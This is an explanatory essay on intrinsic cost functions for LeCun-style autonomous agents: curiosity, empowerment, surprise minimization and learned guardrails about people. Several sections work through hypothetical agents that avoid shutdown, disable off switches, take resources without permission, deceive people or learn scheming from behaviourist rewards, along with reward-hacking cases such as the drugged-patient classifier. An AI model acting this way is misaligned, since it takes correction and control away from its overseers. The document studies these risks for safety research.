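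In Breakout, the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing the last life brings back the familiar starting screen, so the curious agent learned to stay alive. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it did worse than a random agent. Burda and colleagues suspect that following curiosity often raises the score because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. Everyday environments such as kitchens are not designed to do this.

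The known failure is the "noisy television". Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. The agent could then produce prediction errors at any time. This drastically slowed the agent's progress towards the goal of the maze, although some agents learned to reach the goal after long training.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured the damage to the world model in a grid of 900 cells. In half of them, the agent saw a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and in the other half it saw new random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps with a prediction-error reward that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the model's average error on the fixed patterns was 7.11. Predicting 0.5 for every black or white pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the model had apparently learned almost nothing.

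An encoder that discards unpredictable details should help, and the JEPAs in the experiments by Sobal and colleagues did ignore noise that changed in every frame. But if a television shows a still picture until someone presses the button, the encoder may keep the picture because it persists, and every press produces another prediction error. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) avoids a similar problem by measuring novelty as the number of steps from familiar images, so an image one action away doesn't count as new, however different it looks.

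Prediction error is also hard for a planner to use, because the planner can't compute it before knowing the outcome. As an alternative, Pathak and colleagues proposed in 2019 to train several predictors and reward actions whose outcomes the predictors disagree about. The predictors will at first disagree about television static too, but after enough data they should all predict the same average grey, and the reward disappears.

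### Information gain and learning progress

Random pixels are surprising but teach the agent nothing. Information gain measures how far an observation changes what the agent believes about its environment. If p(θ) describes its beliefs about the model's parameters before seeing the data D, the gain is

IG = KL(p(θ|D) ‖ p(θ))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the agent's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a lever either always opens a door or never does, and the agent considers both equally likely. The agent also watches a pixel that it knows is random.

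| | First pull of the lever | Second pull | Each look at the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The exact calculation is impractical for a large neural network. *VIME* (2016) approximates the beliefs with a separate bell curve for each parameter. Its agents explored simulated control tasks significantly better than agents with simpler exploration rules. The agent's total reward is the task reward plus a weight η times the change in these beliefs (*Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model*, 2018).

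Learning progress is easier to compute. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network, g, to predict the error that the world model would have made before its latest update. The reward is this expected error minus the actual error now, both on a logarithmic scale:

r = g(o[t], a[t]) − ln MSE[t]

If the expected error was 0.25 and the current error is 0.10, the reward is about 0.92. For static, the error stays the same, so the average reward is close to zero. Hou and colleagues report that their agent visited more of a 3D maze than agents with other curiosity rewards, and scored higher in Atari games with added noise.

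They also describe their reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem proves only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the gain and that both are zero together, so a large reward can still accompany a small gain. Another of Schmidhuber's rewards from 1991, which measures improvement in the predictions, reduced the error on the learnable cells to 2.94 in the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic*. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that learning progress remains an abstract target for which researchers have only proxies.

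Even a perfect measure of learning progress would not distinguish useful from useless knowledge. A robot could make steady progress by memorizing the spines of all the books in a library, or by finding out how each vase in the house breaks. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes an alternative, competence progress, which rewards an agent for getting better at achieving goals. This avoids the noise in camera images but makes the choice of possible goals more important.

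Curiosity also does not fit neatly into LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost, because the curiosity value of a state depends on what the world model has already learned. Even with a fixed formula, the cost of the same state can change as the model learns.

### Surprise minimization and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle starts from the opposite idea, that organisms act to avoid surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability of an observation, −ln p(o). One objection is that an agent could then simply stay in a dark, silent room, where it can predict everything.

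Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012). They argue that p describes the observations typical for an agent of its kind, rather than what the agent has recently observed. People do not typically starve in the dark, so a person who stayed in such a room would soon be in a very improbable state.

Keramati and Gutkin show what this means for the cost. They let the probability of an internal state be proportional to e^(−D(H)). The surprise is then

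−ln p(H) = D(H) + a constant

so minimizing surprise is the same as minimizing the homeostatic drive. The reply to the dark-room objection works, but only because the set points are now part of p. A designer who uses surprise as a cost still has to decide which states should count as normal.

If the agent learns p from its own experience instead, the result depends on the environment. In *SMiRL* (2019), Berseth and colleagues rewarded such agents for reaching states like those they had already visited. The agents learned to clear rows in Tetris and dodge fireballs in a version of Doom, because a full board or a hit would have led to unfamiliar states. In a quiet room, nothing disturbs the agent, so the dark-room objection applies again.

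Newer systems of this school combine preferences with information gain. *AXIOM* (Heins and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learned ten simple games within 10,000 steps each. It chose actions by the sum of their expected reward and expected information gain. Its preferences came from the games' own rewards, so the experiment shows that the method learns quickly, but not that surprise can replace a cost function.

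### Influence as the capacity of a channel

LeCun's drive to influence the world also has a formula. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat the world as a channel through which an agent sends messages to its own future. The actions are the signals and the later state is what arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state that follows, and I is mutual information. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, including ways it never uses.

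When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. On an open grid, a robot that can move in four directions or wait can reach 13 squares in two steps, so its empowerment is 3.7 bits. In a corner it can reach 6 squares, or 2.6 bits, and in a locked cupboard only one, or 0 bits. Uncertain outcomes lower empowerment. For example, a lamp that ends up in the chosen state nine times out of ten adds 0.53 bits instead of the 1 bit a fully reliable lamp would add.

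The empowerment formula alone can replace several other drives. A robot with a dead battery or a broken leg can reach few states, so the agent has a reason to recharge and avoid damage. It has no reason to watch a screen of random noise, because its actions don't affect what appears there. But a remote control with 1,000 channels gives it almost 10 bits of empowerment, far more than the open floor does. Empowerment measures how many distinguishable states the agent can reach, regardless of their importance, so it depends heavily on which differences the encoder records.

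The formula is also hard to compute, since five choices at each step allow almost ten million sequences of ten actions. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) therefore trained a network q to guess the actions from the first and last states. Its success gives a lower limit:

I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log q(a|s, s′)]

H(A) measures how varied the actions are. The network does the same job as the inverse-dynamics networks that helped encoders find the robot in a video.

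Recent work has mostly used empowerment as a measurement. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated it for agents built on language models and found that it correlated strongly with task success. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its later actions. They prove a limit on the sum of plasticity and empowerment over the same period. An agent with as much control as possible would therefore respond less to what it observes, including corrections from people.

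### How a small change in one weight reverses a plan

An agent with several drives needs weights to compare them. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) combines two needs of a mobile robot in one signal:

M = ξ₁·(1 − b) + ξ₂·τ

where b is the battery level and τ is the share of the available time that has passed. The signal adjusts how the robot learns and decides, but a planner could also use the same sum as a cost. Suppose that ξ₂ = 1 and the robot can either recharge fully before its delivery or leave at once. The table also includes a brief recharge.

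| Plan | Battery deficit | Time used | Cost if ξ₁ = 0.95 | Cost if ξ₁ = 1.05 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge fully | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Leave at once | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Recharge briefly | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

With a weight of 0.95 the robot leaves at once, and with 1.05 it recharges fully, even though its surroundings are the same. Measuring the battery in per cent instead of as a fraction would multiply its effective weight by 100.

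No pair of positive weights makes the brief recharge the best plan, because one of the extremes always has a better weighted sum. Adding the squares of the two needs instead makes the brief recharge best. How each drive's cost grows with the need can therefore matter as much as the weights.

The weights can also shift during training. Burda and colleagues divided the curiosity reward by a running estimate of its spread to keep its size steady. As the agent learns and its errors shrink, this division enlarges the remaining errors, so curiosity doesn't fade as the formula alone would suggest. Dulberg and colleagues (2023) gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over every action. According to Yoshida and colleagues, this made learning more efficient in complex environments. A designer must still decide how the learners compete, or leave that choice to an outer search over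 many agents.

### Why hunger, pain and curiosity can favour control

Byrnes argues that three of LeCun's drives give an agent reasons to gain control over its circumstances. If the cost function penalizes a low battery and people might not recharge the agent, it benefits from being able to recharge without permission. If people might damage it or fail to protect it, controlling them reduces that risk. If people might not provide enough new experiences, a curious agent benefits from being able to get them itself. Persuading or deceiving people could serve all three drives.

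A calculation shows how this could happen in a planner. Suppose an empty battery costs 100 and people forget to recharge the robot on one night in a hundred, so the expected cost is 1 per night. Keeping a socket for itself adds 0.2 per night for effort but reduces the chance of an empty battery to one night in a thousand. The expected cost falls to 0.3, so the planner chooses to keep the socket. Adding a cost of 1 for taking something people need would raise the total to 1.3 and reverse the choice.

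The argument therefore depends on the other terms and their weights, on a world model that can predict what people will do, and on a planner or critic that takes distant consequences into account. A robot arm that plans a few movements ahead doesn't meet these conditions. Byrnes is writing about much more capable agents, and LeCun's design is meant to lead to such agents.

One of two replies Byrnes considers is to leave out the three drives. He answers that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that many other aims create the same incentive. For example, an agent whose only aim is to design a better solar cell can also use money, equipment and protection from being switched off.

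The other reply is that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity too and can still be good colleagues, so we should simply treat the agents well. Byrnes answers that people also have motives such as kindness and friendship, and want to follow social norms. Someone who lacks these motives may cooperate while it benefits them and stop when the situation changes. Good treatment keeps cooperation in an agent's interest for longer, but it doesn't add the missing motives. Whether designers can add them depends on whether they can write cost terms about people.

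### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, made part of this reasoning mathematical. They define the power of a state as the average reward an agent could obtain from it under many different reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

V*_R(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s if R is its reward function.

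Suppose an agent that maximizes only its long-run reward can either let someone switch it off for good or go to any one of 99 other states and stay there. If we assign 100 different rewards to the 100 final states in every possible order, being switched off earns the highest reward in only 1% of these orderings, and the best policy avoids it in the rest. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result for environments with suitable symmetries, in which one choice leads to all the kinds of options that another does, and more.

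Their theorems assume a finite number of states, full knowledge of the current state and a policy that is optimal for its reward. The strongest results also require the agent to give nearly full weight to the distant future. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to many decision procedures that are not optimal.

Critics have mainly questioned what results about "most reward functions" mean for a real agent. Designers don't pick a cost at random, and the theorems allow exceptions, such as a cost that penalizes resisting the off switch. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they are biased towards choices that keep more options open, leave less to chance and preserve their desires, but not generally towards acquiring resources or improving themselves. He considers this weak support for predictions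 of catastrophe.

The count also depends on how a designer divides the world into states. If the designer treated 99 ways of being switched off as separate states, the advantage of staying on would almost disappear. Byrnes's argument does not rely on a count over random cost functions, because it concerns particular drives that LeCun proposes to build in.

### LeCun's view of dominance

Anthony Zador and LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Our ancestors lived in social groups where status helped them survive and have children, so they evolved a desire for it. Machines have no such history, so on this view they will want power only if somebody builds in that desire.

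In an online debate that followed, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off and it can prevent this, its best plan for fetching coffee includes preventing it, even if the robot has no survival instinct. LeCun replied that the example assumes designers capable of building such a machine would be foolish enough to give it that objective without safeguards.

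The two sides disagree more about safeguards than about whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Even if LeCun is right that it doesn't, a planner can choose control as a means to another goal. His reply therefore depends on whether the guardrail terms in the cost function cover the harmful plans the planner might find. His list of built-in drives also includes one to influence the world, which makes some control a goal in itself.

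### Maximizing a person's empowerment

Some researchers apply the formula for influence, called empowerment, to the person an agent is helping. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin, Kiciman and colleagues, 2020) adds the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. The assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants, which helps when the real goal isn't one it would have considered. In a grid world, the assistant helped a simulated person by moving blocks out of the way.

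Du and colleagues also tested an assistant on a more difficult task, a game in which people steer a spacecraft to a landing site. They replaced empowerment with a quicker estimate, the spread of states the person would reach by acting at random. The assistant stabilized the craft without knowing the landing site, and people landed more successfully with its help.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues (2024) measure how much the person's actual actions reveal about later states. They train a network to compare how likely a future state is after the person's action with how likely it is on average. Their assistant did better than the earlier method in the block world and also worked in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. Their proof that this objective is related to the person's own reward relies on simplifying assumptions, including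 that the person is equally likely to have any reward function.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) applied the idea to a programming assistant. The assistant writes the predictable code and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. The study was small, but the participants were doing ordinary work, and no one stated a goal in advance.

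The method becomes less reliable when several people are present. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner placed an assistant and two simulated people in grid worlds. An assistant that increased one person's empowerment could greatly reduce the other's influence and reward. Maximizing their joint empowerment reduced this harm but lowered the first person's reward.

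People don't always want more options. Someone who is trying to stop gambling may ask a robot to lock away their bank card, which lowers their empowerment. The remote control with 1,000 channels is a problem here too, because the robot could score well by handing it over instead of opening a heavy door.

The formula also protects the robot's off switch only weakly. Suppose a person can bring about 1,000 outcomes, and the switch adds one more. Disabling it lowers the person's empowerment by 0.0014 bits. If the robot can give the person ten more outcomes by staying on, the person gains about 0.014 bits, so the robot's best plan is to disable the switch.

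## Cost terms about people, and the changing representation they read

A cost term about people has to rely on what the encoder has learned, because no sensor measures a person's joy, pain or consent the way a battery sensor measures charge. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests several such terms, which would lower the intrinsic cost when the agent is in the company of people, interacts with them, receives praise or perceives joy nearby, and raise it when people are in pain. LeCun compares the last of these drives to empathy in social animals but gives no formula for any of them.

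### Submission, empathy and kitchen knives

LeCun has since returned to the subject several times, usually briefly. In a post that Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* reported, he wrote that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning.

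LeCun's most specific statement was a reply to Geoffrey Hinton. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that Hinton suggested giving AI a "maternal instinct" in August 2025. LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own approach. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants systems that can act only to achieve given goals, within guardrails that include empathy and subservience to humans. He would add many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially with a kitchen knife in the hand. He and Hinton agree less than his reply suggests, because Hinton had argued that trying to keep superintelligent machines subservient won't work.

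LeCun, now executive chairman of the company AMI Labs, gives each level of a hierarchical planner its own guardrails in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University. In the slides, he writes that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints", but he doesn't explain how to compute them or mention empathy. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he predicts that people will remain the boss of AI research assistants that are better scientists than they are, because people will decide what the assistants work on.

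The knife rule is simple enough to write as a formula:

C = v·n·(1 + 4k)

Here v is the speed of the robot's hand in metres per second, n is 1 if a person is within reach and 0 otherwise, and k is 1 if the hand holds a knife and 0 otherwise. Swinging a knife at 2 metres per second next to someone has a cost of 10, swinging an empty hand at that speed has a cost of 2, and swinging either in an empty room has a cost of 0. The robot can measure v from its motors, but it relies on the encoder for n and k. If the encoder gives a knife and a spoon the same representation, the rule fails because k is the same for both. The formula also assigns a cost of 2.5 to slicing bread slowly beside someone, so the designer soon needs exceptions.

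Subservience is harder to define because two people may give opposite orders. In his reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), Roman Leventov adds that a totally controllable robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Byrnes's frozen classifier

Byrnes tried to make the social drives concrete enough to program. He was guessing at what LeCun had in mind, and invited him to supply something more exact. In Byrnes's version, a robot records video while it moves around, perhaps at random. Paid raters then score the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions:

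- Is the robot interacting with people?
- Are people nearby experiencing joy?
- Is the robot in the company of people?
- Is someone praising it?
- Is someone in pain?

A program combines the answers in a weighted average, with a negative weight for pain. A network learns to predict this score from a frame. The designers then freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost, next to the terms for energy, damage and curiosity, so that a higher score lowers the cost. Freezing the network meets LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost never change, but the network brings human labels back into an agent that was supposed to learn without them.

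Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, in their delirium, they thank it again and again. The table compares this scene with two ordinary ones, whose ratings are made up. The total is the average of the first four ratings minus the rating for pain.

| Scene | Interaction | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
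| Drugged patients | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Conversation over dinner | 8 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Exercises after a knee operation | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 7 | −0.75 |

The scene with the drugged patients receives the highest total the scale allows, and the exercises come last, although the patient needs them. Changing the size of the weights wouldn't help, because the scene with the drugged patients gets the best possible rating on every question.

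Byrnes doesn't claim that the robot would necessarily start buying heroin. A person can know that the drug feels good and still not want it, and a critic that hasn't been trained on such a scene may not predict its low cost. LeCun's design weakens this protection because the planner can apply the intrinsic cost directly to imagined states.

Better questions would help somewhat. Raters could judge whether the people in a picture have consented, but a patient on a drip looks the same in a single frame whether or not they agreed to it. One reader of Byrnes's essay proposed a more careful criterion based on how people would judge the outcome beforehand if they were fully informed and nobody had manipulated them. Byrnes agrees that LeCun's wording is easy to improve, but he presents the drugged patients as one of a nearly endless number of cases that the classifier could score wrongly.

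The scheme works only if the classifier correctly classifies scenes unlike those the raters saw, and the critic correctly estimates the future cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Meanwhile, the planner searches for whatever either of them scores too favourably.

Another reader suggested training mainly on unlabelled video of people. This could reduce the number of ratings needed, because a small classifier can use the features a video model has already learned. But a network that predicts the next frame has no output for how the people in the video feel, so someone still has to provide labelled examples.

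### Features that nobody named

Byrnes's classifier takes video frames as input, whereas the cost module in LeCun's agent reads the latent representation. When a reader pointed this out, Byrnes replied that using the latent representation might make generalization easier but rating harder. If a patient is physically comfortable but distressed, the representation may mostly describe the comfort at one moment and the distress at another, and raters who see only the patient can't know which they are rating.

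The agent might find "pain" by itself if its network learned to store each independent cause of its data, such as an object's size or colour, in a separate component. Researchers call this disentanglement and have long hoped that networks would achieve it without labels, but Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee it.

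A small case shows why. Let p be a person's pain and b the brightness of the room, and suppose the two are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define

u = (p + b)/√2 and v = (p − b)/√2

The new quantities are also independent, have the same distribution and contain the same information. An encoder that stores u and v therefore explains the images exactly as well as one that stores p and b, but a change in pain now affects both components. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent features with a probability density. LeJEPA is an especially clear example because its target, the isotropic Gaussian, is the same in every direction.

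Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Random starting values and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

The theorem doesn't rule out disentanglement when the designer can make further assumptions. In video, for example, a program may be able to separate pain from brightness if they change at different rates. Someone must then look at examples to find out which of the two components is pain. This may not take many examples, since Locatello and colleagues later found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to select a good model, even when the labels were imprecise.

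Those datasets mostly showed simple objects whose shape, size and angle were known exactly. Raters can't observe pain or consent in the same way. A classifier trained on pictures of people in pain may learn to detect grimaces. It would then miss a patient who hides pain and respond to an actor who feels none.

### How retraining can change what a fixed cost measures

Suppose the designer has found the right feature after all. The first component of the representation, s₁, measures a nearby person's pain, and the second, s₂, measures the brightness of the room, both relative to their average. The fixed cost is C(s) = s₁. The agent goes on learning, and retraining turns the space by 90 degrees:

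s′ = R·s = (−s₂, s₁)

The world model turns with it, so that Pred′(s′, a) = R·Pred(s, a). Because a rotation leaves lengths unchanged,

‖Pred′(s′[t], a[t]) − s′[t+1]‖² = ‖R·(Pred(s[t], a[t]) − s[t+1])‖² = ‖Pred(s[t], a[t]) − s[t+1]‖²

Prediction is exactly as good as before, and a Gaussian distribution is still Gaussian. But the cost module still reads the first component, which now contains −s₂.

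| Situation | Pain, s₁ | Brightness, s₂ | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In pain, bright room | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Comfortable, bright room | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Comfortable, dark room | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Before retraining, the robot had a reason to relieve the patient's pain. Now it turns on the light and ignores the patient, even though the cost formula is the same. A test of the world model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the change.

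If an encoder continues training from its existing weights, its representation may rotate more gradually. After a rotation by θ, the first component is cos θ·s₁ − sin θ·s₂. If pain (s₁) and brightness (s₂) are independent and have equal variance, the cost's correlation with pain is cos θ, which is 0.98 at 10 degrees, 0.71 at 45 and zero at 90. Past 90 degrees the correlation is negative, and the robot would prefer people to be in pain.

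LeCun's proposal includes retraining. In his 2026 slides, he recommends adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. In a JEPA, the encoder usually learns together with the world model.

The distance to a goal image doesn't have this weakness if the retrained encoder processes the goal image again, because the goal and the predicted state then turn together and the distance between them stays the same. A designer could protect a rated cost in a similar way by storing the rated images as well as the classifier's weights. After every update, the program would re-encode the images and refit the classifier. The cost module would then no longer be immutable, and someone would have to control who may refit it and with which images.

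Image search has a practical version of this problem. When developers replace an encoder, the vectors they stored for old pictures are no longer comparable with those the new encoder produces. In 2020, Yantao Shen and colleagues proposed training the new encoder to keep its vectors comparable with the old ones, so that developers don't have to encode the whole collection again.

### When the agent's concepts change

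A rotation keeps all the information, so a designer can undo it, but learning can also remove distinctions. Dupoux and colleagues give the example of babies, who at six months can tell apart monkey faces as well as human faces, but by nine months have specialized in human faces and lost sensitivity to the others. Refitting the cost can't restore a lost distinction, as with the robot whose encoder had discarded the lamp.

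Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers what happens when an agent replaces its whole model of the world. The agent's goal refers to states in the old model, so it may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. One remedy he explores is to match the two models' states probabilistically, with probabilities chosen to make the models behave as similarly as possible. Each new state is then assigned the average value of the old states it matches.

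Suppose the old model has only two states, "the patient agrees", with a cost of 0, and "the patient refuses", with a cost of 10. A better model adds a state for patients who agree because they are afraid of the staff. These patients cooperate almost exactly like willing ones, so the procedure might match them 90% to "agrees" and 10% to "refuses". Their inherited cost is 0.9·0 + 0.1·10 = 1, although most people would put it close to 10. The match reflects how the patients behave but not why consent matters. De Blanc tried his approach only on small artificial examples.

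In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a difficulty that exists even if the agent's model never changes. He argues that people care about things in their own picture of the world, including many that they can't observe, such as the happiness of someone they will never meet. The designer has to find what corresponds to these things in the agent's model, if anything does. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures from two possible worlds, one with a genocide under way in an obscure country. He would much prefer the other world, but if the pictures don't draw his attention to the killing, he will rank the two about equally. Byrnes's raters have the same problem because they can score only what they notice.

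### Slow change and readable states

In the discussion of *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a reader asked how anyone could reliably point to something in a world model that may be a "shifting inscrutable mess". The essay itself is fairly optimistic and argues that LeCun's agent should be easier to inspect than others because it plans explicitly with a separate predictive model. If people can decode the predicted states, they can check a plan for catastrophic ones before the agent acts. The essay warns that this advantage could disappear if developers train all the modules together, since the world model or the configurator might then learn policies of its own.

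Leventov has a similar hope. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, he suggested training additional networks to translate the agent's states into text people can read. He also counts a module as "immutable" if it changes very slowly, under human supervision, from one version of the AI to the next. The world model could change slowly too, so that the cost terms, the translation networks and people's understanding of the AI all have time to adapt. He suggests that the upper levels of the representation should perhaps change little within any five-year period, because most people couldn't adjust to a new kind of mind faster than that.

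In the rotation example, slow change would give supervisors time to notice that the cost was becoming less closely related to pain, though they would need a set of rated test scenes to do so. But the slowness is a serious drawback, since LeCun defines intelligence partly as fast adaptation to new situations. An agent whose upper levels stay nearly the same for five years could still learn movements, but it would be slow to acquire new concepts. Leventov also admits that he doesn't know how to begin training the translation networks alongside the critic.

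His other proposal is an "Altruism Controller", a module that records how much the social and self-serving terms usually contribute to the cost in each context. Saving power may reasonably dominate the planning of a single arm movement, while the happiness of people nearby should usually dominate the plan for a day. If self-serving terms influence a plan unusually strongly, the controller triggers planning at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the planner. Leventov concedes that the controller might fail, or that the robot might tamper with it. It would also miss the drugged patients, because the social terms dominate that plan, as they should, and the controller measures only how much those terms count, not whether they are right.

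Leventov considers giving the AI access to signals from people's brains so that it could recognize unhappiness more directly. He isn't sure this would be wise, and it might be more dangerous than useful. He would also add modules to the critic that judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, psychology and other disciplines. A commenter replied that he would have no idea what code to write, even if one person's opinion settled what those standards were. Leventov later answered by proposing to use a language model as the agent's teacher.

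### What freezing the encoder costs

A simpler remedy is to freeze the encoder, as in DINO-WM. A cost computed from the encoder's output then always uses the same features. The predictor can improve without changing what the cost measures, although its errors still affect the predicted states that the cost evaluates.

The agent then has only the distinctions the encoder had learned by the end of training. Dupoux and colleagues regard fixed models as one reason AI systems have difficulty in real life. New data differ from the training data in unpredictable ways, and a larger training set can't fix this because real life always contains new cases and keeps changing. The problem is worse for cost terms about people, because clothing, gestures and customs change more than the shape of a cup does.

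A designer could instead keep two encoders, a frozen one for the guardrails and a learning one for everything else. To evaluate a plan, the agent would need to predict the frozen features as well. An extra network D could learn this from unlabelled images, because both encoders can process the same image x:

L = ‖D(Enc_new(x)) − Enc_old(x)‖²

The cost would take D's output as input. If retraining rotated the representation, D would learn to rotate it back. The guardrails would keep their meaning, but they would still miss anything the old encoder failed to represent. D might also be unreliable for predicted states unlike any real image it was trained on.

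### Safety constraints learned from failures

Robotics researchers have tested learned constraints on hazards that are easy to see but hard to describe in a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag without spilling its contents. They trained a world model on recordings of successes, random movements and failures, then trained a classifier to recognize failures from the latent representation. The classifier returns a safety margin m(s), which is negative for failure states.

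A state can look safe when an accident is already inevitable. The method therefore estimates the worst margin the robot will meet if it does its best to avoid failure from now on:

V(s) = min{ m(s), max over a of V(Pred(s, a)) }

Suppose the bag is upright, with a margin of 1. If the robot pulls hard, the bag tilts and the margin drops to 0.3. Whatever the robot does next, the bag then falls over and the margin becomes −1. The tilted state has V = min(0.3, −1) = −1, so the filter blocks the pull and selects a safer action. A rule based only on the margin of the next state would have allowed the pull.

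The filter is stricter than a guardrail in LeCun's sum of costs because it overrides any action that it predicts will make failure unavoidable. In a sum, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty for a spill.

In simulation and on a real arm, the filters helped prevent spills and keep the robot from knocking objects over. They worked both with policies learned by imitation and with people steering the arm. This shows that a designer can specify at least some constraints in a learned representation by giving examples. But the method needs recordings of failures, which researchers can collect by repeatedly spilling a bag of sweets but not by injuring people.

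*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2025), a second study from Bajcsy's group, is closer to the problem of pain because an ordinary camera can't directly detect the hazard. The robot had to keep something from overheating, but with only camera images, it could learn to avoid seeing the failure instead of preventing it. The researchers improved the representation by adding another sensor that the robot needed only during training. A robot that looks away from people in pain would have the same fault. The missing sensor is easy to identify for heat, but it isn't clear what sensor could correct the fault for pain.

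The filter can also misjudge situations that were missing from the world model's training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy therefore had the robot treat very uncertain predictions as unsafe. They calibrated the uncertainty threshold on held-out data, and the robot avoided hazards absent from its training. Byrnes sees some promise in keeping an agent close to familiar situations, but objects that the obvious ways of doing so would also stop it from learning new things and doing research. That would be a serious limitation for the agents LeCun wants to build, though it matters little for a robot arm that handles bags.

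### Human social drives as a short program

Byrnes thinks the problem probably has a solution, because most people have social drives and their brains must compute them somehow. He estimates that the human counterpart of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and that an AI would need only a fraction of them. However, he says nobody knows what those lines are.

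A short program can't list everything that hurts people, so it must detect pain in a representation that each brain learns differently. Byrnes proposed a mechanism in *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* (2024). The brain learns to predict its own innate reactions, such as the response to an injury, from the person's thoughts. Thinking about someone else's injury activates some of the same learned features as thinking about one's own, which triggers the same prediction. If innate circuits also detect that the thought is about another person, they can turn this signal into sympathy.

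In LeCun's agent, the robot's own damage sensor could replace the raters. A small network would learn to predict damage from the latent representation and would keep learning as the representation changed, so a rotation would disrupt its predictions only temporarily. The designer would then apply the network to scenes in which a person is hurt. This works only if the encoder represents damage to the robot and injury to a person in similar ways, but damage such as an overheated motor may have little in common with human suffering such as grief. The robot would also need a reliable way to tell whether a representation is about itself or someone else.

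Byrnes has written more about reward function design since 2025. In *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming*, he criticizes rewards that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and its effects. If training punishes stealing only when someone detects it, the agent may learn not to get caught. He argues that human social rewards also depend on what people are thinking, so a person can feel guilty about a theft that nobody will discover. This objection suggests that the labels used for the classifier in LeCun's guardrails matter as much as its accuracy, because raters will give good scores to harm they don't notice.

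In two essays on social drives later that year, Byrnes distinguished a reward for other people's wellbeing from a reward for their approval. The first can lead to compassion, but people can also avoid the discomfort of a victim's suffering by no longer thinking of the victim as a person. The second makes people follow social norms and seek status. In December 2025 he called for reward function design to become its own research field, and he still doesn't have a formula he would trust in a powerful AI.

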